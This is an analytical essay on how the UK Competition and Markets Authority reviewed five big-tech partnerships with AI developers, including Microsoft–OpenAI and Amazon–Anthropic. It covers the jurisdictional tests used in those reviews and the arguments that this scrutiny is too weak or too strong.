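# Is the UK competition authority's scrutiny of AI mergers too weak or too strong?

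## How the CMA decides whether an AI deal is a merger

The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) reviews mergers in the United Kingdom. Between December 2023 and March 2025 it examined five deals between large technology companies and developers of artificial intelligence (AI), and it stopped none of them. Three involved Microsoft, which had partnerships with OpenAI and Mistral AI and had hired almost all of Inflection AI's team. In the other two, Amazon and Google's parent company, Alphabet, had each formed a partnership with Anthropic.

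Critics disagree about whether that record shows too little scrutiny or too much. Digital rights campaigners objected when the CMA dropped its OpenAI inquiry, as National Technology News reported in *UK competition regulator drops probe into Microsoft-OpenAI partnership*. Critics who want more scrutiny think large companies can gain a hold over AI developers through deals that merger law does not cover. Others think the CMA looks at deals it should leave alone. The legal news service MLex, in *UK decision not to probe Microsoft-Mistral leaves more questions than answers*, called the grounds for suspecting that Microsoft might gain influence over Mistral "threadbare at best" and warned that the CMA's approach might discourage investment. Both complaints are mainly about jurisdiction, the CMA's power to review a deal at all.

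### Why AI partnerships drew the CMA's attention

Foundation models, such as OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude, are large AI models, trained on broad data, that developers can adapt to many tasks. Training one takes a great deal of computing power, which most developers rent from cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Those companies also build their own models and offer other developers' models to their cloud customers, and some own search engines and office software that now include AI features. The same company can be a small developer's supplier, distributor, investor and competitor.

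The CMA's *AI Foundation Models* (2024), an April update to a review begun the year before, described three risks. Companies that control compute, data or expertise might withhold them from challengers. Companies with strong positions in consumer or business software might steer customers towards particular models. Partnerships between leading companies might extend their existing market power. The CMA counted more than 90 partnerships and strategic investments involving Google, Apple, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia. Its chief executive, Sarah Cardell, said in a CMA press release that the authority had started out curious and now had "real concerns".

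The CMA accepted that independent developers might need partnerships to succeed, and did not treat such deals as bad in themselves. It was more worried about partnerships in which one side already had power over an important input or a route to customers, the models were highly capable, and one side gained influence over what the other built or sold. It also noted that merger rules would not cover every partnership and might miss some harmful ones, and that some deals "may have been structured to seek to avoid them". It responded by reviewing more partnerships, partly to find out which kinds the rules covered.

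### The legal tests

The CMA can act only on what the Enterprise Act 2002 calls a "relevant merger situation". For a deal that the companies have already completed, this means that:

1. two or more enterprises have ceased to be distinct;
2. the deal meets either a turnover test or a share of supply test;
3. the CMA refers the deal for in-depth investigation within four months of its completion, or of the material facts coming out if that is later.

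An "enterprise" is the activities, or part of the activities, of a business, and need not be a company. In its summary of the Inflection case, *Microsoft Corporation's hiring of certain former employees of Inflection*, the CMA took the view that a team with its know-how can count as an enterprise.

Two enterprises cease to be distinct when they come under common ownership or common control. Control has a much wider meaning here than in everyday speech. Section 26 of the Act, in *Part 3 Mergers*, covers anyone able "materially to influence the policy" of a company, even without a controlling interest in it. The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025) distinguishes three levels:

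- **Material influence** is the ability to influence a company's policy materially. Policy here means how the company behaves in the marketplace, including its strategic direction and its commercial objectives.
- **De facto control** is the ability to determine that policy without legal control of the company.
- **A controlling interest** is legal control, which usually comes with a majority of the votes.

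An investor who can veto a company's proposed strategy may have material influence over it, while one who can set the strategy has de facto control. The CMA accepts that there is no "bright line" between the two, and it looks at how a relationship works in practice as well as what the contracts say.

Material influence can come from votes, board seats or a commercial relationship. For example, an investor might be able to block a special resolution, which needs three quarters of the votes in a UK company, or a lender could threaten to withdraw a loan unless the company drops a plan. The law firm Morrison Foerster notes in *UK CMA Provides First Insights into the Application of UK Merger Control* that the influential party need not own any shares. This matters for AI because a developer may depend more on its cloud contract than on any one shareholder.

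A move up from one level to the next can count as a new merger between the same two companies. Under *Part 3 Mergers*, an investor with material influence over an enterprise may bring it under its control a second time by gaining the power to control its policy, and again by acquiring a controlling interest. The law firm Macfarlanes describes the rule the same way in *Open and shut lessons from the CMA’s Microsoft OpenAI merger inquiry*. The OpenAI inquiry depended on this rule because the CMA believed Microsoft had held material influence since 2019, and it was too late to review that first step.

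The size tests keep out deals with little connection to the UK. The turnover test is simple: in the 2024 cases, the target's UK turnover had to exceed £70 million. Many AI developers had high valuations and low UK sales, so the share of supply test mattered more. A deal meets it if the merging businesses together supply or acquire at least 25% of goods or services of some description in the UK, and the deal adds to that share. The description need not match a market as an economist would define it, which gives the CMA room to choose. In the Inflection case, the CMA counted UK visits to chatbot websites in a single month and put OpenAI's ChatGPT on Microsoft's side of the ledger. The combined share came to more than 25%, though Inflection's chatbot added somewhere between nothing and five percentage points. (Both size tests have changed since 2025, and the revised CMA guidance also covers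 a new "hybrid" test.)

The four-month limit stops the CMA from reopening old deals, but the period starts only once a deal is complete and its material facts have been disclosed, so a secret deal is not protected. The Act also allows extensions in certain circumstances.

If a deal passes these tests, the CMA begins Phase 1, its first review, in which it considers whether there is a realistic prospect of a "substantial lessening of competition" in the UK. If there is, the deal can go to Phase 2, an in-depth investigation. UK law does not generally oblige companies to notify their mergers, so the CMA has a mergers intelligence function that looks for deals worth investigating. It picked out the OpenAI partnership and both Anthropic partnerships because it saw a reasonable chance that they would meet the test for Phase 2.

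The standard of proof in Phase 1 is low for both jurisdiction and harm. To establish jurisdiction, the CMA needs only to believe that it "is or may be the case" that a relevant merger situation exists. When it finds that a deal does not qualify, it has decided that the deal does not meet even this low standard.

### Three partnerships put through the tests

Microsoft's deal with Mistral, a French developer, was the easiest of the five for the CMA to decide. According to the CMA's *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with Mistral AI* (2024), Microsoft put €15 million into convertible bonds, debt that would turn into shares at a future funding round. The bonds were part of a €120 million issue in which Nvidia invested more than Microsoft. At Mistral's valuation of about $2 billion, Microsoft would end up with less than 1% of the company. Microsoft had no board seat and no special voting or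 veto rights.

Microsoft's shares and votes alone clearly did not give it material influence over Mistral. But Mistral had also committed to using Microsoft's Azure cloud and to offering its main commercial models there, and the CMA spent most of its decision on these contracts. The CMA reasoned that a compute contract could give a cloud company material influence if the contract made the developer dependent on that company. Signs of dependence would include an exclusive contract that locks the developer in, or terms that limit how the developer may sell its own technology. A distribution contract could have the same effect.

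Neither contract did so here. Azure accounted for a "relatively modest proportion" of the compute that Mistral had under contract. Mistral's models were also available through Amazon's cloud, through the data company Snowflake and on Mistral's own platform. Neither contract required Mistral to get Microsoft's consent for any course of action. The two companies had also discussed joint research, but the CMA thought this was unlikely to give Microsoft any real influence. On 17 May 2024, the CMA concluded that it had no jurisdiction, one day after formally launching the case and about three weeks after inviting comments (CMA, *Microsoft / Mistral AI partnership merger inquiry*, 2024).

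The result was harmless to Microsoft, but the CMA's reasoning could apply to many deals besides one for a stake of less than 1%. MLex thought the dependency test "so vague and broad" that it cast suspicion over almost any large technology company's investment in an AI developer. The CMA gave no figure, such as a share of a developer's compute, above which dependence begins, but it did say which contract terms would worry it, and a company that wants to avoid meeting the test can leave them out.

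Amazon's partnership with Anthropic was far larger. According to the CMA's *Amazon.com Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024), Amazon invested $4 billion through two notes convertible into non-voting shares. It put in $1.25 billion in September 2023 and the remaining $2.75 billion the following March. Anthropic made Amazon's cloud business its primary cloud provider, agreed to build and run future models on Amazon's own chips, and promised Amazon's cloud customers access to future generations of its models. The compute, distribution and licensing arrangements were all non-exclusive.

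Amazon obtained rights that a purely financial investor might not expect. It could consult with and advise Anthropic's management on significant business issues. According to the CMA's summary of *Amazon.com Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC*, it also had the right to be notified first of any potential change of control of Anthropic, so that it could make a counteroffer.

Amazon consistently denied that any of this amounted to material influence. The CMA said that such rights and agreements could in principle contribute to material influence, but it did not decide whether Amazon had it, because the deal met neither the turnover test nor the share of supply test. Anthropic's UK turnover was not above £70 million in its last financial year. For the share of supply test, the CMA gathered data from both companies and from third parties and tried various ways of describing and measuring what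 the two companies supplied, but none produced a share of 25%. On 27 September 2024, it therefore decided that the deal fell outside its powers.

Two months later the CMA decided the Alphabet case on the opposite ground. Google had bought non-voting shares in Anthropic in several rounds and had lent it money through convertible notes. The CMA's *Alphabet Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024) redacts the sums and the size of the stake for commercial confidentiality. Google also supplied compute and distributed Anthropic's models on its cloud, both non-exclusively. A side letter, first signed in October 2022, gave Google the right to consult with and advise Anthropic's management on significant business issues. The CMA learned of these rights only in April 2024, and only because it was already asking about Amazon.

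This time the CMA did decide whether there was material influence, and found that Google had none over Anthropic. Google had no votes and no board seat. Other investors had the same or similar consultation rights, and their interests would not necessarily match Google's. The CMA also read many internal documents and found a lot of contact between the two companies, but most of it was technical. It found no evidence that Anthropic deferred to Google in setting its commercial policy. The CMA therefore did not need to decide whether the deal met the share of supply test, although it had considered whether the test might be met on the basis that Google and Anthropic offered two of the world's leading foundation models.

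The CMA thought Anthropic was not dependent on Google partly because Anthropic had other suppliers, including Amazon, its primary cloud provider. That argument is weaker when applied to Amazon, but the CMA never had to apply it there. Both findings were also based only on the evidence and contract terms at the time. The Alphabet decision covers the partnership "in its current form", so a later change in the terms could raise the question again.

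### What the CMA decided in the five cases

In each case the CMA invited comments from outsiders before it formally launched its inquiry, and the gap could be long. In the CMA's *Microsoft / OpenAI partnership merger inquiry* (2023), it invited comments in December 2023 and formally launched the inquiry in March 2025, the day before the decision. The formal stage took 50 days in the CMA's *Microsoft / Inflection inquiry* (2024) and 26 in its *Alphabet Inc. (Google LLC) / Anthropic merger inquiry* (2024). The Amazon inquiry formally opened on 8 August 2024, according to PYMNTS's *UK’s CMA Decides Amazon-Anthropic Partnership Won’t Lessen Competition in AI*.

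| Deal | Comments invited | Formal launch | Decision | Test that settled the case | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft/OpenAI | 8 Dec 2023 | 4 Mar 2025 | 5 Mar 2025 | Control: no move from material influence to de facto control | Found not to qualify |
| Microsoft/Mistral | 24 Apr 2024 | 16 May 2024 | 17 May 2024 | Control: no material influence | Found not to qualify |
| Microsoft/Inflection | 24 Apr 2024 | 16 Jul 2024 | 4 Sep 2024 | Competition: no realistic prospect of a substantial lessening | Cleared in Phase 1 |
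| Amazon/Anthropic | 24 Apr 2024 | 8 Aug 2024 | 27 Sep 2024 | Size: turnover and share of supply both too low | Found not to qualify |
| Alphabet/Anthropic | 30 Jul 2024 | 24 Oct 2024 | 19 Nov 2024 | Control: no material influence | Found not to qualify |

Of the five deals, only Inflection passed every jurisdictional test and was cleared on its merits (CMA, *Microsoft Corporation’s hiring of certain former employees of Inflection*, 2024). Press reports have often wrongly called all five decisions clearances. Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft’s $13 Billion OpenAI Tie-Up Cleared by UK Watchdog* (2025) does so, although the CMA said that its finding in that case "does not constitute a finding that no competition concerns arise". The PYMNTS headline about Amazon's partnership goes further, since the CMA never decided whether the partnership would lessen competition. It had found that it lacked the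 power to consider that question.

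## The criticism that AI partnerships and team hires escape control

Merger law applies to specific events, such as one company buying another or gaining a new level of control over it. A large technology company can gain influence over an AI developer more gradually. It can invest in several rounds, supply the computing power on which the developer trains its models, and take a licence to those models, without any one step amounting to a merger. It can also hire the developer's staff without buying the company. Critics who find the CMA's scrutiny too weak say that AI deals have used both methods.

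Campaign groups put this argument to the CMA while its inquiries were open. The free-speech group Article 19 and six other organisations, including the digital rights group Foxglove and the Mozilla Foundation, argued in *Submission to CMA on Microsoft-OpenAI “partnership” merger inquiry* (2024) that Microsoft's influence over OpenAI went far beyond its reported $13 billion investment. Microsoft was also OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider and appeared to have privileged access to its technology. The groups asked the CMA to look past "carefully lawyered contractual terms" to how the partnership worked in practice.

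Four months later, several of the same groups made a similar case about the Inflection, Mistral and Amazon deals in Article 19's *CMA’s invitation to comment on AI partnerships and other arrangements* (2024). They thought the deals differed in form but served one strategy of bringing promising startups under large companies' control before they became serious competitors. They wanted the CMA to consider the deals' combined effect and, in Foxglove's words, to "potentially undo" them.

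Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI is the best test of the argument about gradual influence, because the CMA eventually accepted many of the facts behind that argument.

### How the time limit ran out on the OpenAI deal

Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in July 2019, putting in $1 billion. According to the CMA, its mergers intelligence function did not think the deal merited an investigation, because the AI sector was at a much earlier stage and OpenAI was not selling anything in the UK. The CMA probably could not have done much anyway, because without UK sales the deal was unlikely to meet either of the size tests.

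Microsoft invested in OpenAI again in March 2021 and put in another $10 billion in January 2023, two months after ChatGPT's release. On 1 February 2023 it sent the CMA a briefing note about the new agreements. The CMA again decided not to investigate, this time because Microsoft had probably had material influence over OpenAI since 2019 and the new agreements had not changed that.

By the time the CMA opened a case in December 2023, only a further step up, to de facto control, would give it jurisdiction.

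This history is the critics' best evidence. In 2019 there was almost nothing in the UK to review, and by 2023 the time limit for reviewing the step that mattered had passed. In between, OpenAI had become a leading AI developer and Microsoft's total investment had grown to about thirteen times the original sum, but in the CMA's view none of this had raised Microsoft's level of control. Germany's competition authority reached a similar conclusion. According to Article 19 and its co-signatories, it decided in September 2023 that Microsoft had not broken German notification rules, but that the authority would have to look again if Microsoft's influence increased.

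The time limit does not always protect the companies. The law firm Weil points out that Google's 2023 investments in Anthropic were widely reported, yet the CMA did not send its first enquiry letter until June 2024. To show that it was still in time, the CMA relied on the unpublished side letter that the two companies had last re-signed in August 2024. Weil concludes that a confidential side letter can restart the four-month period even when the partnership is widely known. Microsoft and OpenAI had announced their 2019 deal publicly, which gave the CMA much less scope to argue that it was still in time.

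### What the CMA found about Microsoft's influence over OpenAI

The dismissal of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, prompted the inquiry. The board of OpenAI's non-profit parent removed him on 17 November 2023, and two days later Microsoft announced that it had hired him. A large majority of OpenAI's staff then threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the board reinstated Altman and resigned, and Microsoft publicly confirmed that it would hire any who wanted to join. Altman was back by the evening of 21 November, and most of the board members soon left. Article 19 and the other groups thought this proved that Microsoft "ultimately pulls the strings" at OpenAI.

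The CMA read the companies' internal documents and took a milder view. Microsoft had less than an hour's notice before Altman's dismissal became public, and the board's reasons had nothing to do with the partnership. Microsoft then had very little direct contact with the board. The CMA accepted that Altman might not have returned without Microsoft's support, but OpenAI's own staff and executives had organised the petition and put pressure on the board. Microsoft gave its views on new board members only through Altman, and they were not decisive. The CMA called Microsoft "an influential actor, rather than a driver of these events".

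That seems a fair reading of the documents. Still, the offer to hire everyone probably gave Microsoft influence that did not depend on votes or board seats, because Microsoft already had the computing power and a licence to much of OpenAI's technology, so the staff could have continued much of their work there.

Microsoft had few formal rights over how OpenAI was run. Its vetoes were mostly the usual protections for a financial investor, and it had never used an earlier right to appoint a director to the non-profit's board. But it had regular contact with OpenAI's senior managers, and the CMA found instances where it had used its position as the largest funder to exert "considerable influence" over commercial policy. The CMA redacted the details, as it did at many other points in the decision. This influence had weakened by the time of the decision. Microsoft had given up its observer's seat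 on the non-profit's board after about seven months, the board had grown from four members to ten, and in October 2024 OpenAI had raised $6.6 billion from investors that included Thrive Capital, SoftBank and Nvidia as well as Microsoft.

Microsoft had a stronger hold over OpenAI through computing power, which it had supplied exclusively for years while OpenAI's needs grew rapidly. The CMA found that this exclusive arrangement gave Microsoft a way to put significant pressure on OpenAI, and had affected OpenAI's ability to sell its models and to work with some companies that used other clouds.

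Microsoft also had an exclusive licence to most of OpenAI's intellectual property, though OpenAI kept the right to use it too. In early 2023 OpenAI approached Microsoft about working with a company whose software competed with a Microsoft product. The collaboration did not go ahead, and the company built its own product using OpenAI's publicly sold interface. But when Apple wanted to put ChatGPT features on its devices, Microsoft seems to have been content for OpenAI to make the deal.

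Early in the inquiry, OpenAI denied that Microsoft had even material influence over it, but in September 2024 it told the CMA about Microsoft's position over five critical inputs and gave examples of Microsoft using them as leverage. OpenAI was not a neutral witness, since it was planning a restructuring and thought Microsoft might use its rights to gain more influence in the process. But the CMA's document review also pointed to a high degree of influence.

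Then, on 21 January 2025, Microsoft announced that the companies had changed their contract. Microsoft would now have a right of first refusal on new computing capacity, so OpenAI could go elsewhere for whatever Microsoft did not supply. OpenAI could also build its own capacity, mainly for research and training. The new terms allowed it to pursue the Stargate Project, a venture with SoftBank, Oracle and the investment company MGX that planned to spend an initial $100 billion on infrastructure. Microsoft remained the exclusive supplier for the interface through which other businesses use OpenAI's models.

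The CMA reached its decision six weeks after these changes, "particularly in light of" OpenAI's reduced dependence on Microsoft for computing power. Macfarlanes suggests the companies may have changed some of their terms in response to the inquiry. OpenAI's growing demand for computing power could also explain the new contract. If Macfarlanes is right, the inquiry reduced Microsoft's influence over OpenAI without the CMA establishing jurisdiction, but it also gave the companies fifteen months to renegotiate their terms and avoid a review.

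### Why "a high degree of material influence" was not enough

The CMA concluded that Microsoft had "a high degree of material influence" over OpenAI but did not control it. Material influence ranges from a modest say in a company's policy to a position just short of deciding it, and an increase within that range is not grounds for a merger review. Microsoft could therefore become much more influential than it had been in 2019 without the CMA being able to review the change.

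The CMA did not find that Microsoft had de facto control of OpenAI because there was too much evidence of OpenAI acting independently, including over its computing supply, its new investors and its dealings with other companies. Microsoft pointed out that OpenAI had launched ChatGPT Enterprise, a product aimed at Microsoft's business customers, in August 2023. Macfarlanes expects examples like this to be an important part of the defence in future cases.

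Companies under review usually deny having influence, as Amazon did. Microsoft acknowledged that it had been able to influence OpenAI materially since 2019, but the admission did it little harm because it meant Microsoft had acquired that influence well outside the time limit for review.

Foxglove said the decision showed that the CMA had been "defanged". Its co-executive director, Rosa Curling, blamed the government and pointed out that a former Amazon executive had become the CMA's interim chair a few weeks earlier, according to the BBC's *UK competition watchdog drops Microsoft-OpenAI probe*. The appointment does not explain much of the decision, though its timing looks bad. The CMA had already found under the previous chair that it lacked jurisdiction in three AI cases. In February 2023 it had also taken the view that Microsoft's influence dated from 2019, which ruled out most of the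 case before it began.

Curling also told the BBC, wrongly, that the CMA had decided everything was "absolutely fine all along". Joel Bamford, the CMA's executive director for mergers, wrote that the decision did not give the partnership "a clean bill of health", and that the CMA had to work within the limits set by Parliament. This answers well the charge that the CMA saw nothing wrong, but it concedes much of the wider criticism. The CMA had been worried that Microsoft might restrict its rivals' access to OpenAI's models, in cloud computing and in office software, and it never decided whether that was likely.

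### Why hiring Inflection's team counted as a merger

The CMA's record on team hires gives the critics less support, although these hires look like an even easier way around merger law because the hiring company buys no shares.

In March 2024 Microsoft hired almost all of Inflection's staff, including two of its founders, Mustafa Suleyman and Karén Simonyan. It also paid for a non-exclusive licence to Inflection's intellectual property, and paid Inflection and its shareholders to give up any legal claims over the hiring. The CMA does not publish the sums, but Article 19 and the other campaign groups put them at $620 million for the licence and $30 million for the waiver.

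Microsoft told the CMA that it had not acquired a business. Each employee it hired had resigned from Inflection and accepted an individual offer, and no offer depended on anyone else accepting. Inflection still owned its chatbot, Pi, and could license its technology to anyone. In Microsoft's view, it had gained only "factors of production", which a company can obtain by hiring people.

The CMA applied a test from a 2015 Supreme Court case about the ferry company SeaFrance. The test is whether the buyer gets more than it would by acquiring the same assets separately on the open market, and whether the extra value comes from the assets having been combined in the old business. The CMA thought Microsoft had gained much more from Inflection. AI products go out of date quickly unless someone keeps developing them, so the development team is the core of the business. Inflection's team brought established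 projects and shared ways of working to Microsoft, where it continued its consumer AI work.

It also did not matter to the CMA that the offers were separate. Microsoft had made the waiver agreement a condition of the offers, and as a result the core team moved together. So many people left that Microsoft also agreed to have some of them give Inflection technical support during the transition. The CMA said that the team and its know-how would have counted as an enterprise even without the licence.

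Weil calls this a "significant expansion" in how the CMA applies its powers, though it notes that not every transfer of employees will qualify. The decision matters beyond Inflection because other companies have made similar deals. ABC News' *UK competition watchdog clears Microsoft's hiring of AI startup's core staff* reports that Amazon hired the chief executive and key employees of the AI developer Adept in 2024 and licensed Adept's systems and datasets, and that three US senators then called for an investigation of the practice.

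Size was the harder test to meet. Inflection's UK turnover was too low, so the CMA relied on share of supply. It counted visits to ChatGPT's website as Microsoft's because of Microsoft's material influence over OpenAI, which brought the combined share to 60–70%. The figures left out app visits and some smaller chatbots, but the CMA thought including them was unlikely to bring the share below the 25% threshold.

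Microsoft objected that a group of employees has no share of supply, and that Pi and its users had stayed with Inflection. The CMA replied that Pi's traffic just before the deal was the best available measure of the business that had moved. So Microsoft's influence over OpenAI, which the CMA could no longer review, helped the CMA establish jurisdiction over the Inflection deal. A company with only a small chatbot business and no partner like OpenAI might hire a similar team and stay below the threshold.

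The European Commission's experience suggests that the target's size is the more serious obstacle. According to Bird & Bird's *When does the hiring of another company's staff require merger control approval?*, the Commission also decided that the Inflection deal was a merger, but could not review it because Inflection's turnover was too low. Seven member states asked the Commission to take the case under a special referral procedure. They had to withdraw their requests when the EU's Court of Justice ruled in September 2024 that the Commission had been using the procedure unlawfully.

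In a passage that Article 19 and its co-signatories quoted, Jacob Schaal and Tekla Emborg had written on the legal site Verfassungsblog that the Inflection deal was "essentially a killer acquisition without any formal acquisition" and fell outside EU merger rules. They were right that the Commission would be unable to act, but the reason was Inflection's turnover, not the lack of a formal purchase.

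In a killer acquisition, a company buys a rival and stops its products from becoming a threat. The CMA did not think Inflection was much of a threat. Its chatbot, Pi, was about as capable as many competing chatbots, but it had few users and had struggled to keep them. Pi's selling point was emotional intelligence, which competitors did not see as a serious challenge and could copy if customers came to value it. Inflection's plans to sell models to businesses were at an early stage, and none of the potential customers the CMA heard from named a feature that made its models more attractive than those of established suppliers.

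The campaign groups had rated Inflection more highly than the CMA did, noting that it had raised $1.3 billion and had launched a model to compete with OpenAI's GPT-4 only weeks before the deal. The CMA's evidence is better, since it had internal documents and had spoken to competitors and potential customers. But the CMA answered a narrower question than the groups had asked. A large company could absorb several small developers, none of which matters much alone, and pass the CMA's test each time. The CMA said it was aware of the other partnerships forming in the market, but it did not assess their possible combined effect.

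### Whether the companies meant to avoid review

The campaign groups claimed that the deals fall outside the law and also that companies designed them to. In their May 2024 submission, they wrote that large technology companies had "carefully structured deals to avoid scrutiny". This second claim requires evidence of intent, and the groups offered little.

A partner at Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm with a stake in Anthropic, described the Inflection deal as a new way for the biggest technology companies to make acquisitions without scrutiny from the US Federal Trade Commission. This is an informed opinion, but the partner was not involved in the deal.

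Article 19 and the other groups also cited emails from June 2019 in which Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, warned that the company was "multiple years behind the competition" in large-scale machine learning. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, replied that this was why he wanted to invest in OpenAI. The emails show that Microsoft had a strong commercial motive for the deal, but not why it chose a partnership over a purchase.

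The record on Inflection is more suggestive, though still inconclusive. Microsoft told the CMA that buying the whole company would have brought no real benefit, because it already had its own chatbot, Copilot, and did not want Pi's users or another trademark. The CMA found that Microsoft's internal documents supported this explanation "to an extent", but that some indicated further motives, which it redacted. Those might have included avoiding a merger review or been ordinary business reasons.

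Some evidence, however, suggests that Microsoft was not trying to escape scrutiny. It sent the CMA a briefing note about its 2023 agreements with OpenAI. It is also hard to believe that in 2019 anyone at Microsoft was planning around a UK rule about moving from one level of control to the next.

The legal test does not depend on motive. The CMA looks at the substance of a deal, so proof of deliberate avoidance would not have given it jurisdiction over the OpenAI partnership, and good faith did not exempt Microsoft's hiring of the Inflection team from its jurisdiction. The gap that the OpenAI case exposed would exist even if every company had acted in good faith.

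### AI deals since March 2025

The OpenAI decision covered the partnership only "in its current form", and OpenAI was already planning a change that could prompt another review. In December 2024 it had announced plans to turn its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation with ordinary shares. The CMA said it did not yet know how large Microsoft's stake would be or what rights would come with it. If the stake let Microsoft determine OpenAI's policy, it would be a new merger under UK law, and the four-month limit would restart.

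As of June 2026, the CMA's case page for the partnership listed nothing after April 2025, when the CMA published the full decision. This is only weak evidence that it did not investigate the restructuring, because a new inquiry would probably have its own page, and the CMA can also consider a deal and decide not to pursue it without opening a public case, as it did in February 2023. Because it can consider deals privately, it is also uncertain whether the CMA has looked at any AI team hire or licensing deal since the OpenAI decision.

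The CMA has other ways to deal with large technology companies. The campaign groups had asked it to treat the partnerships as possible anti-competitive agreements under the Competition Act 1998, which does not require a merger. Macfarlanes pointed to the CMA's newer powers over companies with "strategic market status" in a digital activity, and thought an investigation of cloud services more likely than one of foundation models. More recently, Stanciuc (2026), in *CMA opens Meta investigation over use of publishers’ content for AI*, reported that the CMA was investigating the terms on which Meta uses publishers' content. That case does not depend on whether one company controls another.

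## The criticism that scrutiny deters investment

Trade associations and many competition lawyers think the same five cases show that scrutiny is too strong. Even where the CMA decided that it had no power to review a deal, the companies had to answer questions, hand over internal documents and wait, in Microsoft and OpenAI's case for fifteen months. These critics say that the legal tests cover too many deals, that reviews take too long, and that investors respond by putting less money into AI. The claim about investors has the weakest evidence, but it matters most because a broad test or a slow review does limited harm if nobody changes their plans in response.

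### How far the tests reach

The technology trade association CCIA, whose members include Amazon, objected to the breadth of the CMA's scrutiny in its 2024 response on Amazon's partnership with Anthropic. It wanted a "bright line" between gaining influence over a company and merely investing in it. CCIA argued that if the CMA could investigate an investor with no majority stake, board seat or veto, minority investors would not know whether their deals could be investigated.

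CCIA also offered a fuller rule of thumb, under which a partnership was unlikely to amount to a merger if the investor took only a minority stake, another significant company had a similar partnership with the developer, other partners kept the technology and resources they needed, and the deal opened a new route to customers. On the public facts, Amazon's deal seemed to meet these conditions.

A bright-line test that counted only votes, seats and vetoes would have missed the influence Microsoft had over OpenAI through supplying computing power. CCIA's fuller rule would probably have caught it, because the supply was exclusive. That rule is quite close to the CMA's reasoning about dependence in the Mistral case. The two sides disagree more about whether the CMA should open an inquiry to look for influence than about what counts as influence.

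CCIA correctly predicted that the Amazon and Anthropic deal would not meet the size test. It said there were more than 300 foundation models, and it could find no category of goods or services in which the two companies together reached 25% and Anthropic added to the share. Amazon might have had more than 25% of public cloud services, but Anthropic did not sell any. The CMA reached the same conclusion about five months after it invited comments. That makes the inquiry look unnecessary, but CCIA admitted that some of the relevant data was not public, and the CMA could not reasonably have relied on an estimate of Amazon's market share from a trade association that Amazon belongs to.

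CCIA also objected to the use of merger review. It argued that the CMA could not review every AI partnership, so by picking a few it might choose winners and losers. CCIA preferred market studies, which look at a whole sector, and conduct rules, which start from behaviour that already seems suspicious. But those tools mostly deal with harm once it has appeared, whereas merger control, which CCIA itself called a "precautionary regime", is meant to prevent it.

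Ronan Scanlan, a lawyer at Steptoe, told Global Competition Review that the Inflection decision could lead to "a vast number of companies having to self-assess" whether hiring staff was a merger. This seems exaggerated for ordinary recruitment, since few companies hire almost all of a rival's staff, and even then merger control applies only if one of the size tests is met. But the law sets no size at which a team becomes an enterprise, so a large company that wants to hire most of a small rival's engineers now needs legal advice.

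### Why a one-day inquiry took fifteen months

The CMA invited comments on the OpenAI partnership on 8 December 2023 and issued its decision 453 days later, on 5 March 2025. Formally, the review took one day, starting on 4 March, but the decision itself gives 8 December 2023 as the date the investigation opened.

The difference arises because the law starts timing Phase 1 only after the CMA gives notice that it has enough information to begin. According to the notice that began the formal inquiry, the CMA's *Microsoft Corporation and OpenAI, Inc. partnership merger inquiry* (2025), the CMA had eight weeks to decide, from 5 March to 2 May, and it used one day.

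Nearly all the work had taken place in what lawyers call pre-notification. Linklaters' *The rise of 'intelligent' partnerships* gave the case that label while it was still open. During this stage the CMA can demand documents, hear from the companies and consult their competitors, and the Phase 1 deadline does not apply. The CMA also decides when it has enough information, so it largely controls when that deadline starts to run. The four-month limit on reviewing completed deals only partly protects companies, because a partnership whose terms keep changing may give the CMA something new to review.

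The other AI cases went faster. Counting from the invitation to comment, the CMA took 23 days to decide the Mistral case, 112 for Alphabet and Anthropic, 133 for Inflection, and 156 for Amazon and Anthropic. These figures exclude earlier private contact, such as the enquiry letter the CMA sent in June 2024 about Alphabet's partnership. According to Weil, the four cases in which the CMA lacked jurisdiction took between two and fifteen months.

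The CMA accepted that the OpenAI inquiry had been slow. The CMA's Joel Bamford wrote that it was "not blind to the length of time" taken and that "pace matters to business confidence and investment", according to ITPro's *The CMA just dropped its probe into the Microsoft–OpenAI deal*. He blamed the complexity of the case, the changing arrangements and a "mutual desire for open dialogue" with the companies. He also pointed out that the other AI cases had taken only a short time, as quoted in Thurrott's *UK CMA Clears Microsoft Partnership with OpenAI*.

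The dates in the CMA's decision partly support him. Microsoft's submission on its material influence over OpenAI is dated 7 May 2024, five months into the inquiry. OpenAI was still producing briefing papers that month and did not change its account of Microsoft's influence until 23 September. Both companies answered further formal requests for information in mid-October, three months before Microsoft announced the new computing terms.

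Even so, the legal question was narrow from the start. The CMA had to decide whether Microsoft's influence over OpenAI had risen to de facto control. It could probably have done so by the summer of 2024, though Microsoft was still OpenAI's exclusive supplier of computing power then and might not have liked the answer.

Scanlan suggested that the CMA could take a "quick look" instead, checking companies' claims with competitors and customers without a full Phase 1 investigation. This would suit a case like Mistral, where the stake was tiny and the contracts were not exclusive. It would have been risky in the OpenAI case, because OpenAI's first account of Microsoft's influence was very different from its later one.

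### The evidence on deterrence

Venture capital investors usually make their money when a startup lists on a stock exchange or a larger company buys it. If regulators seem likely to delay or block sales to the largest technology companies, investors should expect lower returns, and some will invest less or invest elsewhere. Scrutiny of partnerships raises a similar concern, since a developer that cannot get money and computing power from a cloud company has to find them somewhere else. CCIA argued that developers would have fewer potential investors and that more fundraising rounds would fail. It thought this chilling effect was "likely to already be occurring", but gave no example of an abandoned deal.

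CCIA warned that delaying Amazon's partnership with Anthropic would directly reduce the money available to Anthropic, and estimated the sum at about a fifth of the roughly $20 billion that investors had put into generative AI worldwide in 2023. But the review could not have delayed this money, because Amazon had paid the last of its $4 billion in March 2024, a month before the CMA invited comments.

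A second, much larger estimate comes from research for CCIA, which found that regulatory delays to digital services could cost UK consumers between £55 billion and £160 billion in present value. This figure covers consumers' losses and does not measure investment. It comes from a model of the UK's digital markets legislation, which is separate from merger control, and depends on assumptions about how long the delays would last and how fast services would otherwise improve.

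To show how competitive the sector was, CCIA also cited work it had commissioned from the consultancy Copenhagen Economics, which found that a third of more than 250 foundation models had appeared after August 2023. The finding also suggests that developers kept entering the market after the CMA began studying it in May 2023, although most of the reviews came later.

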